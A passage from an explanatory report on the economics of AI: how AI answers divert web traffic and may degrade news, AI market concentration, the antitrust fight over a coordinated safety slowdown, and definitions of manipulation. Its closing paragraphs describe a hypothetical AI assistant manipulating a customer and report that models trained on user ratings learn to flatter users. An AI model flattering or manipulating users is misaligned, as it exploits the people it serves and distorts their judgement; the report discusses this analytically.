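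That calculation holds everything else fixed, so it may understate the damage. Reporters build on what others have already found out, so a smaller stock of knowledge makes new reporting harder. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet illustrate this with a curve on which raising λ from 0.2 to 0.4 eventually shrinks the stock of true information by about 19%. Once λ passes roughly 0.5, the stock dwindles to nothing, and lowering λ afterwards would not restore it because there would be too little left to build on. They chose the curve's shape for illustration, so the 0.5 is not a forecast, but there could be a tipping point even if the exact figure is different.

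More accurate AI could divert even more readers from the sources it draws on. People still click through to sources partly because they know AI makes mistakes. As mistakes become rarer, they have less reason to click, although the AI still depends on people to do the reporting.

Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, adds that the best publishers may leave the open web first. For example, suppose publishers' quality scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. On the open web, a publisher that keeps all its visitors earns $1 per point of quality. If it blocks AI and relies on subscriptions, it earns 60 cents per point minus a fixed cost of $20. When AI answers replace 80% of visits, a publisher that stays on the open web earns only 20 cents per point. One with a score of 100 then earns $20 by staying and $40 by leaving, while one with a score of 30 earns $6 by staying and would lose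 $2 by leaving. Publishers with scores above 50 leave, and the average quality of what AI can freely read falls from 50 to 25. They leave because people can see their quality and will pay for it elsewhere, whereas good sellers leave Akerlof's lemons market because buyers cannot see quality.

Competition among AI companies makes this worse in Peyronnet's model. A single company that thinks ahead would leave publishers enough visitors to survive. When there are many companies, each gains from replacing visits to publishers' sites but shares the damage with its rivals, so together they approach the point where the open web dies out.

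### What the model leaves out

Li (2025), in *Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms"*, praises the model but points out that nobody has given its parameters empirical values. Without even rough estimates of λ, ω and θ, readers can't tell how large the effects are or which matters most.

The last row of the table suggests that this gap is serious. Long before AI, making up a story probably cost less than a tenth as much as investigating one properly, yet far fewer than 97% of newspaper stories were false. Either far more than 60% of readers could spot invented news, or publishers feared lawsuits and losing their reputation. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet acknowledge leaving reputation out. If θ includes legal and reputational penalties, as Li suggests it should, then whether liars can avoid those penalties matters more than the falling cost of writing.

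Li also objects that detection is all or nothing in the model. Real readers catch clumsy fakes more often than polished ones, and their success also depends on how carefully they check. A convincing AI-made video can fool people whom the model counts as informed. Li would let the chance of detection vary with the quality of the lie, and let readers decide how much checking is worthwhile.

Third, Li argues that news differs from science. Advertising pays for much of the news, while patents, grants and subscriptions pay for research, and research findings usually stay useful for longer. A drop in website visits therefore threatens a newspaper more directly than a laboratory. Science could become more like news if people got their science mainly through AI and the rewards stopped reaching researchers.

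### How much traffic AI answers divert

The best evidence on diversion concerns AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. Google made them standard in US search in May 2024 but not in the European Union until 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used the delay to compare about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German versions.

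Average monthly visits from search engines to the English articles fell by 15.7% after the launch. Visits to the German ones fell by 10.8% over the same months, presumably for reasons unrelated to the summaries. Visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to French ones. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at roughly 100 million visits a month. The effect on people who saw a summary was probably larger, since only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and many searches produced no summary. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the measure of visits.

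In a two-week experiment with 1,000 volunteers, Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen found a much bigger effect. The summaries cut clicks to websites by about 40%, as Radsch (2026) reports in *No Cure Without Evidence?*. Users did not rate their searches as better or easier with the summaries. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that the two results may differ because the volunteers were unusually active searchers, or because Wikipedia differs from ordinary publishers.

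Publishers also report large losses of traffic. Ziff Davis, which owns many technology and games sites, said its unpaid referrals from Google had fallen by about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). The owner of the Daily Mail told Britain's competition authority that its click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). These companies want regulators to act, and a fall in visits can have many causes, so their figures are weaker evidence than the two studies.

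Some sites gain from AI Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research showing that Reddit discussions, which AI Overviews often link to, attracted more comments and commenters. Older evidence also suggests that news aggregators can bring publishers readers, since visits to Spanish publishers fell when Google News closed in Spain. But Google News offered links to stories, whereas an AI summary can make visiting the site unnecessary.

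If all of a publisher's income came from search visits, then under the model's formula with ε = 2 and σ = 0.5, a 5% loss of visits would reduce true news by about 3%, and a 40% loss would reduce it by about 29%. Most publishers have other income, and Wikipedia is funded by donations, but many publishers do depend on visits. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found visible advertisements on just over half of the 61,212 pages that the summaries cited.

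Evidence that people have stopped producing information is weaker. Several studies cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, declined after ChatGPT appeared. But some of the missing questions may have already been answered there many times.

### What false content does to prices and purchases

False news can move an entire stock market. On April 7, 2025, a false report that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs spread from social media to news channels. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had been down as much as 4.7% that day. It swung to a gain of 3.4%, then fell back when the White House denied the report. Investors who bought near the top lost money to those who sold to them.

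The correction took minutes because the White House could settle the question and millions of people were watching. Smaller companies get less scrutiny. A 2023 study by Shimon Kogan, Tobias Moskowitz and Marina Niessner examined articles that stock promoters had secretly paid for on investment websites. The articles raised share prices and drew in small investors. After US regulators exposed the scheme, small investors traded less in response to all articles on those sites, including honest ones, and the volume of their trading in small companies' shares fell by 23.5%.

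The evidence on purchases comes mainly from studies of fake reviews. Jesper Akesson and colleagues ran an online shopping experiment with about 10,000 people in Britain in which some products had fake reviews. The fake reviews led shoppers to choose worse products, which cost them an estimated 12 cents or so for every dollar spent.

People produced these falsehoods without AI. The studies show that false content can distort prices and choices, and that the damage can spread to honest sources, but they don't show how much AI has added to the problem. *Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz warns AI’s hunger for internet comments could degrade* (Gioino, 2026) mentions a market fall that followed a gloomy paper by the firm Citrini Research, but a gloomy forecast can move a market without being a false report.

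### What the model's authors would do about it

The 2025 paper says little about policy beyond calling for new rules on intellectual property, accountability and competition. It argues that fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission, was not designed for AI. *AI and the Future of Humanity's Knowledge* (Stiglitz and Ventura Bolet, 2026) makes more specific proposals. It calls for AI companies to pay for the content they use, and for digital taxes to support good journalism through independent institutions. It would also make people who create or spread disinformation liable for it, and require the removal of fraudulent content.

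In the model, payments from AI companies to publishers offset λ, and liability raises θ. If payment by traffic or use were the only measure, publishers of lies would be paid too, and true and false content would grow by the same percentage in the model. Li therefore proposes giving credit and a share of revenue to publishers that meet a standard of verification. The rest would face stricter liability and limits on how far unverifiable claims can spread.

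Small publishers may also lack the bargaining power to get a fair price from an AI company, as Ventura-Bolet points out in *Joseph Stiglitz on AI and the economics of truth*, an Ethosfera interview about the pair's later work. Stiglitz favours Australia's approach, which requires both sides to bargain in good faith and lets the weaker side appeal to the competition authority. He also wants public media with protected independence, and warns that when a government supports the press by buying advertisements, it can steer the money to its friends.

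In September 2025 a US judge, Amit Mehta, refused to give publishers a way to keep their work out of Google's AI products. No publisher had testified, and he wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it". Radsch, who works for an institute that campaigns against monopolies, argues that Agarwal and Sen have now supplied that evidence, and that regulators in the European Union, Britain, Brazil and India can use it. Their experiment supports a claim about lost visits, but it doesn't show what price for content would be fair or how much journalism payment would save.

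### Who should decide what is false?

Liability for lies and special treatment for reliable publishers both require someone to judge which stories are true. Economists should find this awkward. In *The Market for Goods and the Market for Ideas* (1974), Ronald Coase observed that educated people tend to trust governments to regulate goods but not ideas, and he saw no principled basis for the difference.

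Coase thought that the usual economic arguments for regulation apply even more strongly to ideas, since people who spread harmful ideas rarely compensate those they hurt, and the public is hardly better at judging economic policies than at choosing food. Newspapers and politicians make many false statements, yet people would dismiss a "Federal Press Commission" modelled on the agency that polices advertising. He suspected that intellectuals want to regulate every market except the market for ideas, where they earn their living.

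Coase saw several consistent positions. Someone who thinks government is too incompetent to regulate ideas should want less regulation of goods, while someone who thinks it is competent to regulate goods should accept more regulation of ideas. Somebody in between should want less regulation of goods and might want more of ideas. Coase claimed that the same questions apply to both, though not that books and soap need identical rules.

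One reply is that governments have a stake in some ideas that they don't have in goods like soap. An official may gain a lot by ruling wrongly on a story about a minister, but little by ruling wrongly on a soap advertisement. Voters also rely on free criticism to learn when the regulation of goods is going badly. This reply supports protecting political argument, which courts also protect. It is a much weaker defence of fake reviews or forged company announcements, because the facts can be checked and the government usually has no stake in the answer.

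The other reply is that lies lose in open competition. Coase quotes the poet John Milton, who asked in 1644 "who ever knew Truth put to the worse" in a free and open encounter. In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, Milton is right if ω is close to 1. Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, argues similarly that rivalry among chatbots, and between chatbots and other sources, can do much to reduce misinformation, bias and harmful content. Licences and outright bans on content would then be unnecessary, though Zhang supports well-designed transparency rules and audits, and sees privacy and copyright as problems that competition may not solve.

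There is some evidence that a reputation for accuracy can become more valuable when lies become common. In 2025, Filipe Campante and colleagues ran an experiment with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a German newspaper. They showed a random group how hard it is to tell real images from AI-made ones. Those readers came to trust news less, including the newspaper's own, but they visited its site 2.5% more in the following days and were more likely to still be subscribers five months later.

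But a newspaper can profit from its reputation only if readers know where a story came from and go there to read it. An AI summary that blends several sources makes both less likely. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) found that AI search also linked to fewer highly credible sources and more unreliable ones than traditional search did.

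## How much market power do the large AI developers have, and what harm does it do?

Market power harms a market even when every buyer knows exactly what is on offer, because a seller without close rivals gains by selling less at a higher price. This is a separate problem from hidden flaws and false reviews, which can damage even a market with hundreds of competing sellers. The harm from market power is hard to measure in AI because developers spend heavily before they sell anything, and a high price may only cover that spending.

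### What a monopoly costs

Suppose demand for monthly subscriptions to an AI model is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the number sold at a price of P dollars. Each subscription costs $20 to supply, so competing developers push the price down to $20 and sell 80. Many buyers would have paid much more, and together they gain ½ × 80 × $80 = $3,200.

A monopolist maximises (P − 20) × Q, which equals (80 − Q) × Q and peaks at Q = 40. It charges $60 and earns 40 × $40 = $1,600, while the buyers' gain shrinks to ½ × 40 × $40 = $800. Their combined gain falls from $3,200 to $2,400. Economists call the missing $800 the deadweight loss, which is the net value of the 40 subscriptions that people would have bought for more than they cost to supply. The monopolist's $1,600 is only a transfer, like the high price Mara charged Tom.

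In 1934 the economist Abba Lerner proposed measuring market power by the share of the price that exceeds marginal cost, the cost of one more unit:

L = (P − MC) / P.

The index is 0 under competition and 40/60 = 0.67 for this monopolist. At the most profitable price, it equals 1 divided by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage of sales lost when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity here is 1.5 at $60. A seller whose customers leave more readily faces a higher elasticity, so its index is lower.

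Now suppose the developer must first spend $1,600 on training the model. The index is still 0.67, but the monopolist only breaks even. If a regulator capped the price at $20, nobody would train the model and buyers would lose even the $800 they gain from the monopoly. If training costs only $700, a price of $30 would cover it, because 70 buyers would each contribute $10 toward training. A monopolist charging $60 then makes $900 more than it needs to cover its costs. A high markup alone is therefore weak evidence of harm. The price has to be compared with the full cost, including training and the risk of failed models.

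Training costs also limit how many developers can survive. In Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, each seller chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given. With n identical developers, each earns (80/(n + 1))² before training costs.

| Developers | Price | Lerner index | Deadweight loss | Profit per developer before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | 0.67 | $800 | $1,600 |
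| 2 | $46.67 | 0.57 | $356 | $711 |
| 3 | $40 | 0.50 | $200 | $400 |
| 5 | $33.33 | 0.40 | $89 | $178 |

Five developers can survive if training costs $150 each. If it costs $700, only two can, even if nobody has excluded a rival. If the number of buyers also grew fivefold, five could survive again. As rivals enter, deadweight loss falls much faster than the markup, so competition among a handful of developers can remove most of the inefficiency even while they charge well above marginal cost.

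### What pushes AI towards a few sellers

A central question in *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) is whether training costs will grow faster than the market. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. One model can write code, plan holidays and give health advice, so a developer can spread that cost over many uses, which favours large developers. But better models also attract more customers, and they could not tell whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

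The market for chips was far more concentrated than the market for models. Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024, by one estimate. New developers also have to compete for researchers, who prefer to work where computing power is plentiful, and for text to train on. By early 2024, 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software, while Google could train on YouTube and xAI on the social network X.

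User data matter less than the history of social media might suggest. A ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up, whereas people joined Facebook because their friends were on it. Users' conversations help developers improve their models, but Korinek and Vipra doubt that these conversations are the main source of improvement. They also cite work by Joshua Gans showing that a lagging firm can catch up if extra data soon stop helping much.

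AI has another feedback loop that social networks lacked. A developer with better internal models can use them to build the next ones faster. If it moves at twice a rival's pace, a lead worth six months of the rival's work doubles in half a year. METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, so the worry is not just theoretical. The loop gives one developer a lasting lead only if rivals don't speed up as well, and outsiders cannot easily check whether they have.

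Control over distribution can also protect a developer from competition. Google puts AI answers above its search results, and both Google and Microsoft build AI into their office software. A rival with an equally good model has to persuade people to go elsewhere for it.

### What the competition authorities found

Korinek and Vipra report that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) identified three risks in 2024. Firms that control chips, data or computing power might restrict rivals' access to them. Firms that already dominate consumer or business markets might distort the choice of models. Partnerships might extend the power of firms that are already strong.

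The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had obtained shares in revenue, some rights of consultation and control, and commitments from the developers to spend much of the invested money on the investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and for others to get computing power, and could give the investors sensitive information. The report did not find that the companies had broken the law.

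In *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies*, competition economist Caffarra (2024) worries most that technology giants can learn from and steer the startups they fund. The investor sees the startup's research early and has a fallback if its own efforts fail. It may also compete less hard against a firm it partly owns. Caffarra notes that lawyers designed these deals as minority stakes so that they would not count as mergers.

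Deals in which a large company hires away a startup's staff raise a similar problem. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's employees and paid the company $650 million for a licence, leaving little of the startup to compete. Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal have urged the agencies in a letter to review these deals as they would acquisitions. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson announced an investigation of them in January 2026.

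But joining two stages of production can also help buyers. Suppose a monopoly cloud company supplies the monopoly AI developer in the example above, and the $20 per subscription is the cloud company's cost. The cloud company charges the developer $60 per subscription, and the developer adds its own markup and charges $80, so only 20 people subscribe. If the two merge, they charge $60 and sell 40 subscriptions. Their combined profit rises from $1,200 to $1,600, and buyers are better off too. However, the merged firm may then refuse to supply competing developers.

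*Antitrust and AI Key Takeaways from My Congressional Testimony* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank often sceptical of antitrust action against technology companies, concludes that the cloud partnerships are unlikely to be illegal. It argues that competition among cloud companies is strong, so one of them could not easily deprive a developer of computing power. Later events partly support this. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but OpenAI now also buys from Oracle and Amazon. The CMA decided in 2025 that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but not control, and that its merger rules did not apply.

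### Do market shares show power?

At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models, together received 69% of spending on generative AI. Korinek and Vipra report that by November 2024, 16 developers had released models that surpassed the original GPT-4. Users preferred the top-ranked model to the second only about 55% of the time. The startup xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

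Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of businesses' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Two years earlier it had put their shares at 12%, 50% and 7%. Competition agencies often measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares. Under US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if the total exceeds 1,800. These three companies alone contributed 2,693 in 2023 and 2,770 in 2025. The market was therefore highly concentrated in both years, yet the leader lost nearly half its share and another company overtook it.

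*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on bottlenecks in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration is not a reliable measure of market power. A firm can win a large share by being better than its rivals, and measured concentration also depends on how the market is defined. For example, Nvidia can dominate chips while chatbot developers compete with one another.

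Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, argued for restraint in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that concentration "does not seem to be a problem here right now", with at least five frontier developers overtaking one another on benchmarks. Melissa Holyoak, speaking as an FTC commissioner, was less confident that this would last. MLex reports her as saying that industries with high fixed costs and economies of scale tend to consolidate. She said investors were delaying this by funding several competitors at once, and that the pressure to consolidate would increase if their funding slowed.

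### Do prices and profits show it?

Investors are funding large losses at OpenAI. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which means it spent more than two dollars for each dollar of revenue. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months.

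A company losing money at that rate is not collecting monopoly profits, but it could later. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms lost money for years, until most of them gave up and the survivors raised their profits. Investors in AI developers may likewise be accepting losses in the hope of gaining market power.

Prices have fallen very fast. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering questions on a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

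Better technology would lower prices even under a monopoly, so falling prices do not prove that developers compete. In the example above, if the cost of providing a subscription fell from $20 to almost nothing, the monopolist would cut its price only from $60 to about $50. With some other demand curves, it would pass on more of the saving. Still, a 13-fold annual fall in prices would be surprising if developers could ignore their rivals. The estimate tracks the price of a fixed level of ability, so customers who always need the newest model may not see such savings.

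Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it harder to charge high prices for older abilities. Suppose Mara sells an assistant that is worth $50 a month to Tom, and an open-weight rival is worth $35 a month to him but costs him $5 a month to run. The rival would leave him $30 better off, so Mara can charge him at most $20 a month, even if he never switches.

The Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. A month later, the model led the open-weight models on one independent index, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. Amazon released its own open-weight model, Ergo, on December 1. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. If an attempt costs $1 with Opus and 10 cents with Ergo, each success costs about $1.18 with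 Opus and 15 cents with Ergo. A customer who can easily check the results may prefer Ergo, while one who would be badly hurt by a failure has reason to pay Anthropic's price. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, but its stake has evidently not stopped it from competing.

American companies are using these alternatives. A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees, described in The Record, named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as adopters of Chinese models. The chairs regard the trend as a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Their report is still good evidence of competition, because it shows that large customers choose models from outside the leading American companies. If Congress restricted Chinese models more broadly, part of the pressure on prices would disappear.

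All this suggests that the developers currently have limited power over the price of ordinary AI services. Market power looks greater in chips and distribution, and perhaps in the most capable models, where open-weight rivals are some months behind. The main reason to watch the market closely is what could happen if training costs grow faster than the market does or investors stop covering the developers' losses.

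### When profits buy political protection

Market power can also cause harm through politics. In "Towards a Political Theory of the Firm" (2017), the economist Luigi Zingales describes a "Medici vicious circle", named after the banking family that ruled Florence. A company uses its money to gain political power, and then uses that power to make more money. The company can then stay profitable even after its product stops being better than its competitors', because it no longer has to win customers to do so.

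In the earlier example, the monopoly is worth $1,600 to its owner, who would rationally spend almost that much to defend it. The 80 buyers lose $2,400 in total, but each loses at most $40, and few would spend a day fighting for that. If the monopolist hires $1,000 worth of lawyers and lobbyists to keep rivals out, their work produces nothing for buyers, and the waste rises from $800 to $1,800. Gordon Tullock and Richard Posner argued in the 1960s and 1970s that the usual measure of deadweight loss understates the cost of monopoly for this reason.

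Concentration also gives large companies more reason to pay for lobbying. Suppose a favourable law would add $100 million to an industry's profits and cost $30 million to obtain. A company that expects a fifth of the gain would receive $20 million, so it would lose money by paying for the whole campaign and would rather leave it to others. One that expects two-fifths would receive $40 million, so it would profit even if it paid the full cost.

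AI companies' spending on lobbying has risen quickly. According to federal disclosures, OpenAI spent $260,000 on lobbying in 2023, about $1.8 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is less than OpenAI now takes in each hour. Anthropic also spent about $3 million in 2025, and Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, spent about $26 million.

Campaign spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, raised about $125 million in 2025, mainly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety rules.

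These donors wanted different laws, so their money partly cancelled out. This offers some protection against Zingales's circle, but it depends on several rich companies disagreeing. It protects ordinary users less on issues where all the developers have the same interest. The figures don't show what the money achieved, since donors often support politicians who already agree with them.

Zingales's remedies include more openness about companies' political activity, stricter rules for officials who move between government and industry, and more aggressive antitrust enforcement. His argument also gives enforcers a reason to act earlier than price evidence alone would justify, because a company that has already gained political power can obstruct them. Some critics have a moral objection to such power even if its holder never abuses it.

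### Rivalry and caution

Korinek and Vipra accept that competition may encourage developers to cut corners on safety, and that publishing a model's weights, which is good for competition, may become too dangerous. They write that governments might at some point have to give up some of the benefits of competition to prevent greater harm.

Suppose two developers can each release a new model now or spend three months testing it first. If both test, each earns $100 million. If both release now, each earns $80 million, because they pay extra to hurry. If only one tests, it earns $50 million and its rival earns $130 million. Each earns more by releasing now, whatever the other does, so neither tests.

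A binding agreement to test would benefit both developers just as much if the tests were useless as if they worked. Working tests would make the public safer, but useless ones would only make customers wait three months for a better product. Antitrust law is meant to prevent rivals from enriching themselves by agreeing to such delays, and we can't tell from the companies' enthusiasm for the agreement whether safety is their real motive.

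Anthropic wrote in an essay that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to Lawfare, a website on law and security. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) had argued in March that developers want to cooperate to prevent catastrophes but fear antitrust liability, and that policymakers already have the tools to reassure them.

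### The fight over an exemption

By the autumn of 2026, some companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A moat, in business slang, is whatever keeps rivals away from a profitable company. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had at one stage secured a narrower exemption in the annual defence bill.

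Two Republican senators rejected an antitrust exemption for AI companies at a hearing on September 15, according to a Politico account reproduced in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026). Josh Hawley refused to let three or four of the most powerful companies in history "collude together". Ted Cruz accused their chief executives of using talk of disaster to lock in a monopoly, and said they should stop if they were about to destroy the world.

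Any company can stop on its own without an exemption, but in the testing example a developer that waits alone earns $50 million instead of $80 million, and its rival releases an untested model anyway. Hawley's answer is binding law. A law that applies to every developer can end the race without requiring competitors to trust each other. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Two weeks later, Hawley proposed making companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

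Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, had ruled out special treatment much earlier. "There's no exemption from the laws prohibiting collusion," she said in 2024 (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). In the autumn of 2026 she argued in an opinion article that plenty of existing laws can restrain the AI giants, and she discussed this in an NPR interview, *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026). But she does not think those laws are enough. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she calls self-regulation by large technology companies a proven failure and urges Congress to legislate.

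Ferguson, her successor at the FTC, found it suspicious that the companies were asking for both safety regulation and permission to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The companies could reply that Congress may take years to act, and that an agreement could protect the public in the meantime.

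The dispute reached the courts within days of the Senate hearing. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit alleging that the four companies harmed paying subscribers by coordinating to slow AI development. The suit shows that the legal risk is real, though it doesn't prove that the companies made an agreement.

### Hovenkamp's alternative

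In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), Herbert Hovenkamp, a leading American antitrust scholar, rejects both a private slowdown and complete reliance on existing law. He thinks courts are unlikely to accept a "naked" agreement to restrain innovation, meaning one that only limits competition. Profit-seeking rivals would choose the level of innovation that is most profitable for them, which he expects to be far below the best level for society. The monopolist above similarly restricts output for profit when it sells 40 subscriptions instead of 80.

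He objects to Khan's reliance on existing law because lawsuits come after the harm. If lawsuits were enough, he argues, the country would hardly need so many bodies that set safety standards in advance. Legislation could also set such standards, but he considers it too political and too slow for a technology that changes quickly.

He prefers a standard-setting organisation, of which the United States has about 600. Experts from companies, and sometimes governments, agree on what makes a product safe. Members can promise not to release a product that fails the standard, and insurers can refuse to cover it. Courts judge genuine standards under the "rule of reason", so a challenger has to prove market power and actual harm to competition. In one case he cites, a manufacturer of commercial refrigerators lost its challenge because the standards were reasonable and the organisation had not discriminated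 against it.

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name them. Many of the experts instead wanted guidance from the agencies, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. The department's antitrust chief had already said he was open to "creative solutions" while policing unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*. Miller likewise thinks companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

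One of the Chamber's experts thought antitrust law could be an obstacle to an agreement among developers to slow down. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding among engineers, who had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. If judges apply that reasoning to AI, developers cannot defend a slowdown by showing that competition between them is dangerous. They would have to present their agreement as a standard that helps customers get a better product.

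Guidance also leaves some legal risk. A business review letter states only what the Justice Department intends to do, so subscribers could still sue, and successful antitrust plaintiffs normally receive three times their losses. US law limits damages to actual losses for standard-setting bodies that notify the government in advance, but not for the companies that take part in them. This legal risk is the best argument for a narrow exemption, perhaps one limited to specific safety measures that a regulator has approved and can cancel.

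Standard-setting bodies can also become cartels. Hovenkamp describes how makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a vote of the National Fire Protection Association to keep plastic pipes out of its building code. An AI standard could be harder to judge, because the same rule could prevent a disaster and remove the rivals that now limit what the large developers can charge. For example, a standard might require developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release. That would rule out every open-weight model, since nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded.

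## When does AI's influence on customers become manipulation, and why would competition not stop it?

Competition can lower the price of an AI service, but customers may still lose out if developers also compete to exploit customers' weaknesses. Sellers have always tried to influence buyers, and much of that influence is useful, so anyone who argues for regulating manipulation has to distinguish it from ordinary salesmanship.

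### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Suppose Mara earns a commission when her AI assistant sells Tom a payroll program. The assistant would be persuading Tom if it truthfully told him that the program saves four hours a month and showed him how to check. It would be deceiving him if it claimed that the program files his tax returns when it doesn't. It would be manipulating him if it waited to offer a two-year contract until the night before a tax deadline, when his past messages show that he panics. Even if everything in that offer were true, it would work because he was panicking.

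*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's judgement and coercion takes away acceptable options, whereas manipulation steers the judgement without the person noticing, usually by exploiting a weakness. Most deception therefore counts as manipulation, but a manipulator doesn't need to lie. The definition requires both intent and success. Because success is hard to prove, the paper focuses on manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate people.

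The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives a broader definition in *Defining Manipulation* (2025), the first chapter of his book on the subject. On this view, manipulation "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". It is often covert but need not be. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he demonstrates overt manipulation by saying that he will be distraught if people dislike his book, and that he has two children and two dogs to think of.

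The definitions differ on whether some common business practices are manipulation. Uber used to send drivers who tried to log off a message that they were, say, $10 short of earning $330. Susser and colleagues do not count this as manipulation, because drivers can see what the company is doing. They would if Uber secretly timed the messages to days when a driver's bills were due. Sunstein's definition could cover both versions. AI makes the second version easy, since a chatbot may already have information about the bills.

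Each definition also has a vague central term. Sunstein asks how much people must be told about an influence before it stops being hidden, and whether a frightening picture on a cigarette packet would need an explanation of the psychology behind it. Susser and colleagues answer that people can easily guess why the picture is there. They also object that an earlier version of Sunstein's definition depended on whether an influence "sufficiently" engages a person's deliberation, and what counts as sufficient is a question about values. For an economist, the main issue is whether the seller profits from a customer's error, which can happen even when the influence is not hidden.

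### Why an honest firm may lose

Hanson and Kysar (1999), in *Taking Behavioralism Seriously*, based the economic argument on psychology. Legal scholars at the time disagreed about whether consumers overestimate or underestimate the dangers of products. Hanson and Kysar thought the answer hardly mattered, because people's errors are predictable and manufacturers will encourage whichever ones raise sales. Even if nine biases make a product look riskier than it is and only one makes it look safer, the manufacturer will encourage that one.

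Manufacturers can end up exploiting customers' biases without studying psychology. Firms try out many designs and slogans, the ones that exploit a bias earn more, and eventually only firms that use them survive. In a companion article, Hanson and Kysar called this a previously unrecognised source of market failure and used the cigarette industry as their main example.

AI developers have automated much of the trial and error. They adjust models towards answers that users rate highly, and if users rate flattery highly, the model learns to flatter even though nobody chose this. A definition of manipulation that requires intent would have trouble covering such a case.

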